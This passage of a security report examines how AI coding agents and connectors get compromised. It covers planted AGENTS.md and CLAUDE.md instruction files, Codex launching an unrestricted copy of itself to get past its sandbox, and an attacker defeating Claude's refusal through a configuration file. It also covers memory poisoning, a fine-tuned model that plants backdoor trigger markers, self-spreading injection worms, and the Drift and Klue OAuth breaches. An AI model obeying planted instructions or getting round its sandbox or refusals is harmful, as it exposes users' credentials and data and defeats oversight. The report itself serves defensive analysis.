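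Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, showed that a web page can save such a file to Downloads without a click, but they did not show that this had happened to the customer. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow these downloads by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first. The attack then works only if the user starts an agent in that folder. Forever found that users did this at about half of its customers, but these are companies, so the share of individual users who do it could be much smaller.

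Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file, unchanged, on Codex in an isolated virtual machine:

1. The user starts Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task. Codex reads the file.
2. Codex adds a new MCP server to its own settings.
3. The command that starts this server installs the malicious package.
4. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session runs the command, whichever project the user opens.

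After step 2, deleting the AGENTS.md file would no longer stop the attack. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the malware in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once.

Codex's sandbox blocked the download at first, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the restrictions switched off. KIberblick quotes Forever as saying that the model came up with this setting itself, but David writes that the planted file contained instructions to use it. It is unclear how much damage the package would have done to the customer, because the campaign behind it targets Windows, while the planted file relied on a program found only on Macs.

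The researchers wrote their own file for Claude Code and found the agent much harder to fool. The file presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. The change redirected Claude Code's requests, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude made the change in about half the attempts, which let the researchers use the account. They got it to run code in the same session about a fifth of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the one for Codex because the file and its aim were different.

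An injected instruction led to ordinary malicious code in the attack on Codex, and to a stolen credential, without any malware, in the attack on Claude Code.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow instruction files. But Codex already follows AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI could reasonably exclude Downloads from the trusted folders, or have Codex ask the user again when a new instruction file appears.

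### Other planted instruction files

A malicious software library can also plant the file. NVIDIA's AI Red Team found that such a library could use AGENTS.md to give Codex instructions. The attacker must already have code running on the machine, as NVIDIA acknowledges, but the file could keep influencing the agent after the library is gone.

Attackers also plant instruction files in public projects. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) cites a late-October JFrog report of 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files. This count does not measure how many agents read or obeyed the files.

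Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes planted configuration files as the lasting way to get round a model's safeguards. In the clearest example, an attacker changed the instructions of their own agent. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 with help from Claude Code. Claude refused at first. The attacker then pasted a long guide to penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) into CLAUDE.md, the agent's configuration file, and did not need to persuade the model again in later sessions. Recovered records of the campaign cover 34 sessions and 5,317 commands.

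This was not a supply-chain attack, but it shows that an instruction file can change an agent's behaviour for weeks in real use.

Check Point also reports that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1 per cent of the prompts it observed. The company takes this as a sign that indirect prompt injection is increasing, because longer prompts are more typical of such attacks. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) goes further and reports a fivefold rise in detected indirect injections, but Check Point's figure is for longer malicious prompts, and its summary gives no count of planted files.

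### Long-term memory

Some agents save notes about earlier tasks and retrieve the relevant ones later, so a false note can affect a task unrelated to the page or message it came from. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact and relies on it in another session weeks later. By then, the user may have no idea where the fact came from.

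An attacker may be able to plant false entries in an agent's memory through queries alone, without using a web page. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that did this with a 98.2 per cent success rate. That figure measures how often the entries got into memory, so the share of later tasks that went wrong could be lower.

The model itself can also be the source of the poison. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, fine-tuned a model to attack the agent that runs it:

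1. The model gives normal answers but includes hidden markers in them.
2. The agent saves notes based on these answers, and the markers end up in its memory.
3. During a later task, the agent retrieves the notes, and the markers return to the model's input.
4. Together, the markers act as a trigger, and the model switches to the behaviour that the attacker trained into it.

The rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5 per cent to around 90 per cent once the agent had built up its memory. Tests run before release, when the memory is empty, would show only the low rate. The attacker doesn't have to contact the agent after releasing the model, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack required somebody to put the marker in a document that the model would read.

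Clearing the memory would remove the trigger only temporarily, because the poisoned model would write new markers. Replacing the model should be more effective, because a clean model has not learned to react to the markers. They should do little harm even if they stay in memory.

The evidence for poisoned memory comes from experiments and threat models. Chu's survey lists a corrupted memory among three "production incidents", but the entry describes what could happen and names no affected system or victim. Chu also found no benchmark, among those published by April 2026, that tests attacks that persist across sessions. Success rates from separate papers are therefore hard to compare.

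### Settings that run code

Stored settings can be more dependable for an attacker because the agent software acts on them regardless of what the model would output. Criminals already use this method. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) analyses Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that reaches developers through malicious packages on npm and other registries.

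The worm's code runs when a developer installs the package. It searches the computer for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other coding agents, and adds a hook that restarts the malware at the start of every session. It leaves existing hooks in place, so the developer's tools keep working. Removing the original package does not remove the new hook.

Some agents take their standing instructions from text files. The worm adds text to these files that instructs the agent to run the same program without telling the user. For Cursor, it marks the instruction as applying to every conversation and every file. Unlike the hook, which is ordinary malicious code, the added text works only if the model follows it. Tenable documents both methods but does not measure how often models followed the text.

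The worm also tries to evade AI-based scanners. It surrounds its code with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, so that a model asked to inspect the file may refuse to read on. Tenable advises treating such a refusal as a warning sign.

A developer can also pick up malicious settings by opening somebody else's project. Check Point Research found flaws in Claude Code, since fixed, that let settings in a repository run commands or redirect the agent's requests before the user had agreed to anything. The redirected requests exposed the user's access key, much as in Forever's test. According to Check Point, one stolen key could let an attacker read, change or delete a team's shared files. Deleting the settings would not cancel the key, so the user would also have to replace the key.

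### From one agent to another

An injected instruction spreads if an agent copies it into something that other agents read. If it is in a shared document, it can reach the agent of anybody who asks for a summary. An email or chat message carries it to the recipient's assistant, and a repository carries it to the coding agents of developers who download the project. Agents that work as a team also message each other directly, and Chu warns that one compromised member can pass on an attacker's aims because the others trust it.

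Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated an early version of an attack that spreads between AI agents in March 2024. They called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They tested it on email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting a reply. One message contained text that made the model copy it into the reply, along with personal data from other emails. The assistant that received the reply then stored it and could infect others in the same way. The researchers did this in a laboratory, with models that are now old.

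How widely such a text spreads depends on how many agents read each copy and how often they obey it. If each copy reaches n agents, and each of these makes a new copy with probability p, one infected agent infects n × p others on average. With 20 readers and a probability of 10 per cent, each infected agent infects two others on average, and the number of infections grows. With a probability of 2 per cent, the average falls to 0.4, and the spread soon dies out.

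The choice of model could therefore decide the outcome. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool descriptions, some models almost never followed the planted instructions and others did so about half the time. Those attacks did not also require the model to copy the text, so the rates for a self-copying text would probably be lower. But agents in one company often run the same model, so a text that works on one of them is likely to work on the rest.

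Mini Shai-Hulud spreads between developers' agents in real use without depending on a model to copy anything. Its code steals GitHub tokens and uses them to put the poisoned files into every repository it can reach. A colleague who opens one of these projects may start the malware. Cleaning one laptop is not enough, because the developer can download the poisoned files again from a shared repository. Tenable recommends replacing GitHub tokens immediately, without waiting for proof of an infection, because the worm uses them to spread.

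Tests also show that text in a repository can take over an agent without any prior theft. In *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), Singh, Yang and Chen created 696 malicious variants of six GitHub issues from two real projects and reported a headline attack success rate of 79 per cent. An agent asked to fix an issue may also read the comments, linked documents and websites, so an attacker has several places to put the instruction. SmarterArticles describes a December 2025 demonstration in which Rein Daelman of Aikido Security used an issue with hidden instructions to make an agent in Google's Gemini CLI repository leak a GitHub token and Google Cloud credentials. Google fixed the problem within four days. The probable break-in at Cline began the same way, so criminals seem to use this first step too.

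None of these real attacks spread by one model copying an instruction for the next. So far, that has happened only in the laboratory, but attackers already use worms that rely on ordinary code and stolen credentials to plant instructions.

### One instruction, followed through a company

Suppose an employee's agent can read and send email, edit files on a shared drive and change a code repository. An outsider sends the employee an email with a hidden instruction. The table shows what only a permission limit could stop if the model followed such instructions every time.

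| Step | What the instruction can now reach | Limit that would stop this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the email | Every tool the agent has in this session | No other tools while the agent reads mail from outside |
| 2. It searches for passwords and contracts | The whole mailbox, and every file the employee can open | Access only to the conversation and folder that the task needs |
| 3. It emails what it finds to the attacker | Any outside address | The employee's approval for each new outside recipient |
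| 4. It copies the instruction into a shared document | Colleagues' agents, each with its own user's access | Read-only access to the shared drive |
| 5. It adds the instruction to the repository's AGENTS.md | The coding agent of every developer who downloads the change | Human review of every change to an instruction file |
| 6. A developer's agent obeys and runs a command | That developer's credentials, and the systems they open | A sandbox with no credentials and no open internet access |

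The limit in step 1 would prevent all the later steps, but the agent could then do little with the email except summarise it. The later limits leave the agent more useful but protect less. For example, requiring approval for outside recipients would stop the theft in step 3, but the agent could still copy the instruction into the shared document and the repository.

The limits in steps 4 and 5 matter most for the clean-up. If the agent can't write to places that other agents read, deleting the email and checking the agent's own memory and settings may be enough. If it can, the company also has to search the drive and the repository for copies, and then check every agent that has read one.

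## Compromise across organisations: Salesloft Drift, Klue and shared dependence

An attacker who breaks into a connector's supplier can reach many companies without sending any of them a message, because the supplier stores access rights for all its customers. An instruction hidden in an email can reach far fewer, because it can spread only through the documents and code that people share.

### Salesloft Drift: from the supplier to its customers

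Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales-software company. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to visitors, and many linked it to Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. For each link, Drift stored an OAuth token that let it act in that business's Salesforce account.

In 2025, attackers used these tokens to steal data from Drift's customers. The sequence below comes from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* and from Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025):

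1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They copied code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs.
2. They then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
3. From about 8 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
4. They searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Any of these could open further systems.
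5. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was still unclear in September how the attackers had entered the GitHub account. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google's Tyler McLellan explains that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

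Salesloft initially believed the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google counted over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce said the attack affected a "small number of customers", as The Hacker News (2025) reported in August. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. Google's count may include organisations that lost nothing, and some companies that lost data may not have announced it. The true number is therefore probably well above 22, but nobody has shown that it reached 700.

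This was credential theft, not prompt injection. The attackers sent their requests straight to Salesforce, and Drift's model took no part in the theft.

The case is still relevant to prompt injection, because a connector's access rights limit what an attacker can do through it, however the attacker takes control. Someone who took over the chat agent with an injected instruction could have misused the same Salesforce connection, as far as the agent's tools allowed. But that attacker would probably have had to repeat the attack for each customer, whereas the stolen tokens gave access to many customers' accounts at once.

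### What one customer lost

The most detailed account from a victim is Cloudflare (2025). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, used Drift to let visitors contact the company, and used Salesforce to handle customer support. Its investigators reconstructed the following events (times in UTC):

- **9 August:** The attackers test an access token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. The token is invalid.
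- **12 August, 22:14:** They log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the credential from the Drift connection.
- **13–16 August:** They study how the support system works, how many records it holds and how many requests Salesforce allows.
- **17 August, 11:11:** They start a bulk export and copy the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then delete the export job to hide it.
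- **20 August:** Salesloft revokes the Drift connections. Cloudflare doesn't yet know that this concerns its own data.
- **23 August:** Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare.
- **2 September:** Cloudflare notifies its affected customers.

The cases included contact details and correspondence but no attachments. Customers sometimes paste passwords or access tokens into a support request, although Cloudflare doesn't ask them to. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

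A business that had never heard of Drift could therefore have lost a credential because its supplier, Cloudflare, used Drift. It would have learned of the theft 16 days later. The token that the attackers tested on 9 August may have been stolen in the same way, since Cloudflare thinks it could have come from another Drift customer they had already compromised.

It is less clear how much further harm the stolen credentials caused. In late August, McLellan said that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, had seen no further use of them in its current investigations. That was only days after the theft ended, so it is little evidence about later attacks.

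### Gainsight: a second supplier three months later

In November 2025, Salesforce detected unusual activity in applications from Gainsight, which sells customer-support software. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances, according to CyberScoop. A company can have several instances, which are separate copies of the service, so the number of companies affected may be lower.

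Gainsight gave much lower figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gainsight Cyber-Attack Affects More Salesforce Customers* reports that Salesforce first gave Gainsight a list of three affected customers and later a longer one. Gainsight did not publish the new total but referred to a "handful". teiss dates the first unauthorised access to 8 November and reports roughly twenty more suspicious intrusions between 16 and 23 November.

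The attackers claimed that their victims included Atlassian, CrowdStrike and LinkedIn, but none of the companies they named had confirmed this when TechRadar published *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. The article traces the attack to OAuth tokens stolen in the Salesloft breach. If that is right, the attackers used data from one supplier's customers to break into a second supplier, and then reached its customers.

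### Klue: security companies among the victims

Klue provides sales teams with information about their competitors through Battlecards, a product that connects to Salesforce and similar services. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how, on 11 June 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token, which works much like a password, to add code to the service that manages Klue's connections. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and that same morning Klue shut down the affected systems, disabled the stolen GitHub credentials and replaced the OAuth credentials.

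CrowdStrike's investigators could not establish how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token. According to Huntress, one of the affected security companies, Klue had created a credential to test a connection to another service, then abandoned the project and left the credential active (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). Huntress and Klue are probably describing the same credential, though neither account makes this certain.

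FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) reports a confirmed impact on more than a dozen organisations. The stolen tokens were for nine services, including Slack, Google Drive and Zoom, but the theft it describes was from Salesforce. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) names five security companies that confirmed unauthorised access: Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium. FINRA's list also includes BeyondTrust, Snyk and the password manager LastPass, so companies that sell security products were exposed to the same supplier risk as their customers.

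The known losses were mostly sales data. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales communications, but found no compromise of passwords or its products. In *Security Update*, Black confirms that the attacker took Salesforce data from Tanium without affecting its products or cloud infrastructure. One Huntress customer told Millward that the data looked fairly low-level. Contact details and sales notes can still help criminals write convincing phishing messages, and Jamf warned its customers to expect such messages.

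A group calling itself Icarus also sent the victims extortion emails, threatening to publish the stolen data after 22 June. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift, Gainsight and Klue attacks to a different group, ShinyHunters. But FINRA and Huntress both link the Klue breach to Icarus, so it is doubtful that one group was behind all three.

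### What had changed since Drift

| | Drift | Gainsight | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | GitHub account, then AWS | Reportedly with tokens stolen through Drift | GitHub token, then added code |
| Known or suspected theft | 8–18 August 2025 | 8–23 November 2025 | From 11 June 2026 |
| Potentially affected | Over 700 organisations | Over 200 Salesforce instances | – |
| Confirmed | 22 companies by September 2025 | A "handful" | More than a dozen |

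The response to the Klue attack was much faster. Klue began replacing its credentials within a day of the break-in, while the Drift attackers could use their tokens for about 12 days. This may partly explain why Klue had fewer confirmed victims, although it may also have had fewer customers. A quick response could not prevent the theft altogether. The Drift attackers exported Cloudflare's support cases in a few minutes, so even one day is enough time to steal data from many customers.

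The initial weakness was much the same in both breaches. After the Drift breach, Salesloft stopped using GitHub personal access tokens. Klue blocked them across the company only after its own breach, nine months after Salesloft had finished its investigation. Klue also added automatic searches for exposed secrets and better monitoring of its build system.

Microsoft responded to the series of attacks in July 2026 by improving its monitoring of applications connected through OAuth. According to SC Media, the new tools analyse each application's permissions and detect suspicious behaviour almost immediately. The tools could therefore detect a stolen token from the way the thief uses it.

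### The argument that the risk is systemic

A risk is systemic when one failure can harm many organisations at once or spread from one to the next. The argument that AI components create such a risk has four parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Many customers depend on one supplier.** Drift is the clearest case, but the same is true of companies that provide AI models and the systems to run them. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine such platforms that disclosed breaches in October 2026, and updates in early November added three more. One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing because of the attack, so its customers must find a new supplier as well as deal with the breach.

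Read and McCarthy, of Wiz, also traced two keys stolen from one of these suppliers to their later misuse. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested both in a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. One of the two was later used to make about 800,000 requests to AI models over 30 hours, at its owner's expense. Google has seen this kind of theft lead to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

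Competitors may share a supplier too. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, works for the rival AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor was the victim of a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a software component for working with language models, so all three rivals shared an exposure to LiteLLM through their supplier.

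**Competing products can have the same flaw.** Four coding agents from different companies shared the Plugin4Shell flaw, and publishers reuse the same chat templates in many model files. A company that spreads its work over several products may therefore be less protected than it expects. No public report describes a real attack that exploited Plugin4Shell, so the evidence here concerns what attackers could do.

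The October breaches show that many suppliers can also be breached in the same month without sharing a flaw. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or component that linked them. Three suppliers traced their breaches to stolen or misused credentials, while others blamed an old system, a build system or an outside vendor. The attackers shared the aim of finding stored keys, especially those for AI services. Three companies also reported signs of an attack by a "swarm" of AI agents, which could help criminals attack more targets at once.

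**A connector has permissions that its customer may have forgotten.** Qubole, a data-processing service, works inside its customers' AWS accounts. Each customer sets up a role (a set of permissions) and lets Qubole's own AWS account use it. In October 2026, attackers with credentials from Qubole's account used these roles to enter customers' systems (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, *Trusted by Default*, 2026).

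The roles usually require an extra identifier, which is meant to stop outsiders from misusing them. Every request that Morrow and colleagues attributed to the attackers included one and succeeded. In most affected environments, these were the only requests from Qubole's account that month. Many customers seem to have stopped using the connection without withdrawing its permissions.

Once inside, the attackers read whatever data each role allowed and sometimes downloaded whole storage areas. They also collected the customers' own keys, including some for Okta and Microsoft's Entra ID, which control logins to other services, and tested which ones still worked. The attackers were again stealing and misusing credentials. An AI agent connected in the same way would pose the same risk, which depends on the permissions it still holds, even if nobody has used it for months.

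**Customers know little about their suppliers' suppliers.** Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies, including Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Attackers breached Fireworks twice in October 2026. The second time, they got in by breaking into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

Notion then needed a week to find out what it had lost. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives these dates:

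- **2 November:** Fireworks notifies Notion of a theft. The data appears to be artificial test data, not customers' data.
- **3–4 November:** Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks and deletes its data there.
- **6 November:** Fireworks warns that the attackers may have accessed customers' data.
- **8 November:** Fireworks confirms which data the breach affected. It includes transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI.
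- **9 November:** Notion contacts the affected customers.

Fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label linking them to a user or company. But Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, and Notion discovered only during the investigation that Fireworks had kept the transcripts, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*. Even a Notion customer who had read every contract carefully would have been wrong about where their conversations were stored.

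If the attackers took the transcripts in the second breach, the chain had four links: the customer, Notion, Fireworks and the cloud provider. Shorter chains can also surprise people. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers about a breach at Mixpanel, its analytics supplier (*What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, 2025). It later clarified that those affected included some ChatGPT users who had submitted a support request.

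### The arithmetic of a shared connector

Sharing a supplier changes the risk even when the average number of victims stays the same. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year.

In the first version, each organisation uses a different connector, and the compromises are independent. The expected number of victims is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The probability of exactly k victims is:

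P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k organisations from 100. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 victims, each with a probability of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵¹, so the probability of exactly 25 victims is about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁷. Adding the probabilities for 26 to 100 victims hardly changes the result, so the chance of 25 or more victims is about 1 in 10²⁷.

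In the second version, all 100 organisations depend on one connector, which has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. If an attacker takes control of it, all 100 become victims. The expected number of victims is still one, because 0.01 × 100 = 1.

| | Independent connectors | One shared connector |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of victims | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no victims | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance of 25 or more victims | About 1 in 10²⁷ | 1% |
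| Standard deviation | About 1 | About 10 |

In a given year, there is a 99 per cent chance that no organisation is compromised through the shared connector, whereas independent connectors lead to at least one compromise in about 63 per cent of years. When the shared connector is compromised, however, all 100 organisations are hit. An insurer covering all of them would expect the same average number of claims in either case, but with the shared connector it would need enough money to pay 100 claims at once.

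The model leaves out several things that affect how seriously to take this result:

- **Some customers may escape.** If a breach of the shared connector gave each customer only a 30 per cent chance of being hit, independently of the others, the expected number of victims would fall to 0.3. But the chance of 25 or more would still be about 0.9 per cent, because a breach would usually hit around 30 customers.
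- **Organisations use many connectors.** With 20 connectors, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a compromise, an organisation has an 18 per cent chance that at least one fails in a year.
- **The supplier's risk may differ from 1 per cent.** A large supplier can afford better security than most of its customers, but it is also a more attractive target.
- **The first version is too optimistic.** Organisations with different connectors may still share a cloud provider, a software component or an attacker, as the breaches of October 2026 show.
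- **Harm can continue after the first breach.** The model counts only direct victims, but attackers can use stolen credentials against other organisations, as they reportedly did between Drift and Gainsight.
- **Not all victims suffer equally.** A company that loses a list of sales contacts counts the same as one whose attackers reach its production systems.

The third point most affects whether sharing is worthwhile. If a specialist supplier reduced the yearly chance of a breach to 0.2 per cent, the expected number of victims would fall from 1 to 0.2, but there would still be a 1 in 500 chance each year that all 100 organisations were hit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is for 100 organisations to fail together than one at a time. It could be much worse if they provide a service that people cannot easily do without, or if they all need the same few investigators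 at once.

### The case against a systemic risk

A central supplier can also stop an attack for all its customers at once. Google said the thefts ended once Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access on 20 August 2025. If hundreds of customers had each built their own chat agent, each would have had to notice and fix the problem itself. Salesforce also disabled the Klue connection for its customers, and Notion could stop all its dealings with Fireworks within a day. Suppliers that run their own software can also correct a flaw for everyone without waiting for users to install an update.

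Central revocation helps, but it has limits. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens it managed, but customers who had connected Drift with their own access keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Revoking a token also cannot recover stolen data or invalidate any passwords in that data, as Cloudflare's customers learned. According to Mandiant's final summary, the intrusion at Drift lasted until 5 September, more than two weeks after the revocation, although the summary does not indicate that the attackers were still taking customers' Salesforce data by then.

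A second objection is that known incidents involving injected instructions have been small. Deadbugz has no known victims, and the attack on Cline, which probably began with an injection, did little harm. The malicious skills Zenity found may be an exception, but the number of victims is unknown.

All the large cross-organisation losses described here came from stolen credentials. They could have happened with ordinary connected software, and no language model plays a part in the accounts of the Gainsight and Klue attacks. There is therefore strong evidence that many companies can lose data through one supplier, but losses on the same scale from injected instructions are still a prediction.

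The prediction could come true as companies connect agents to more services, because a malicious instruction that an agent follows would then reach more data. But some newer models are less likely to follow such instructions, and an attacker who already has a supplier's tokens has little need to manipulate a model.

### A regulator's advice on shared suppliers

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, treated the Klue breach as a problem of supplier management. Its alert advises firms to check whether they or any of their critical suppliers use Klue. A firm that had never connected to Klue could still have lost data through a supplier that had, much as Cloudflare's customers did through Cloudflare's use of Drift.

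FINRA recommends that firms using Klue revoke and replace the tokens, end active sessions and search their logs for large or unusual exports. It also recommends that all firms review how they would respond to a breach at a supplier. The alert creates no new legal requirements and does not discuss AI.

This advice can help each firm reduce its own exposure, but it cannot show how many firms depend on the same supplier. To find that out, a regulator would have to collect lists of suppliers from all the firms, including the suppliers' own suppliers, and compare them. The alert contains no request for such lists.

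## What each defence stops

After a breach, a company can use a list of its suppliers, or of the components in its software, to work out whom to contact. These lists are part of provenance, the evidence of who made a component and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Provenance: who made a component

To sign a file, a publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint from the contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this publisher signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A registry can also verify publishers by making them prove they control a company's account or web domain. That check could have exposed the fake postmark-mcp package.

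Signature checks don't stop attackers who sign malware with their own keys. Yang and colleagues describe one such attack in *SoK*. Language models sometimes generate the names of software packages that don't exist, and they tend to repeat the same names. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent to install the package. The signature would be valid because the attacker really is the package's publisher.

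An agent may choose a new tool mid-task, so Yang and colleagues want the check to happen then, before the tool runs.

When a volunteer compresses a model into a GGUF file for others to download, the maker's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't show that the chat template is the original. A useful component list would therefore record the template's fingerprint separately from the model's.

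Chu has published a standard format for listing an agent's components, and a program that checks whether a list follows it. Such a list is most useful after someone discovers an attack, because a company can search it for the affected version. It can't show that a remote MCP server has changed its tool descriptions since the company made the list.

### Why code scanners miss written instructions

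A code scanner looks for suspicious operations, such as a program that reads a password file and then opens a network connection. A skill can request the same kind of theft in an ordinary sentence, with no code for the scanner to detect. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising data files whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for validation.

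The researchers tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They tested each scanner that uses a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4 in turn, which is why some results below are ranges.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | No | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | No | 36.1% | 12.0% |
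| Cisco's skill-scanner | Yes | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | No | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Yes | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skillscan-security | No | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | Yes | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

The difference was greatest on a set of skills whose attacks were written mostly in plain language. Cisco's scanner found 7.5 per cent of these with rules alone and 96.8 per cent with Qwen3.6.

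Injected instructions remain harder to detect than malicious code, even for scanners that use a language model. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2 per cent of the skills with malicious code but only 74.8 per cent of those with injected instructions. Sentry's scanner did well on both, finding 98.4 per cent of all malicious skills, but it flagged 937 harmless ones.

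These error rates matter because malicious skills are rare. The most accurate combination in the table, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, finds 93.0 per cent of malicious skills and flags 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. If 0.3 per cent of 100,000 skills were malicious, the share that ESET found, this combination would find 279 of the 300 malicious skills. It would also flag about 6,280 harmless ones, so about 4 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

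Something similar seems to be happening on ClawHub, where SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8 per cent of the skills it has checked. Nobody has found malware on anything like that scale, so most of these warnings must be about skills that are careless or harmless. Users may learn to ignore the warnings.

Yang and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the false alarms they analysed concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it, which is how logging in normally works.

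In about three-quarters of the attacks they missed, scanners that use a language model detected the malicious content but rated it as minor or harmless. Better instructions for the model should therefore help. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for skill-vetter, its combined accuracy score improved in eight of nine tests. A check with Qwen3.6 costs about a tenth of a cent, so cost is not the main obstacle.

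Results also depend heavily on the test set:

- In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner found 91 per cent of malicious skills but flagged 55 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a small local language model made both figures worse, at 85 and 67 per cent.
- In *SkillGate* (2026), a scanner that used GPT-5.4-mini found only 18 per cent of malicious skills, because its final verdict depended on a cautious severity threshold.
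- VirusTotal found 21.6 per cent of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, but its rate was 66 percentage points higher on the 703 skills that came from real attacks. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of those skills, so antivirus companies probably knew the malware already.

A registry's claim that its scanner catches nearly all malware means little unless the registry also reports the false-alarm rate and describes the test. Even an accurate scanner would miss text that appears after the scan, as in Deadbugz.

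### Limiting what an agent can do

Permission limits reduce the harm from an undetected malicious component. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets access only to what its current task needs. An agent that summarises reports, for example, needs to read one folder but not to send email.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) used seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls which functions a program may use, to restrict an AI agent's tools. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fewer attacks succeeded when the kernel allowed only the tools the task required than when it allowed every tool. The model received the same text, including the same list of tools, in both set-ups, so the improvement came from the kernel.

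Least privilege can't stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the task needs. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, the agent needed permission to send messages, and the attacker only changed the recipient and the content.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but even an hour can be enough for a large theft, as the quick export of Cloudflare's support cases showed. A supplier may also store the means to renew its tokens, which an intruder can steal too. Narrow permissions help in both cases, because a token that can read only new enquiries cannot be used to copy old support cases.

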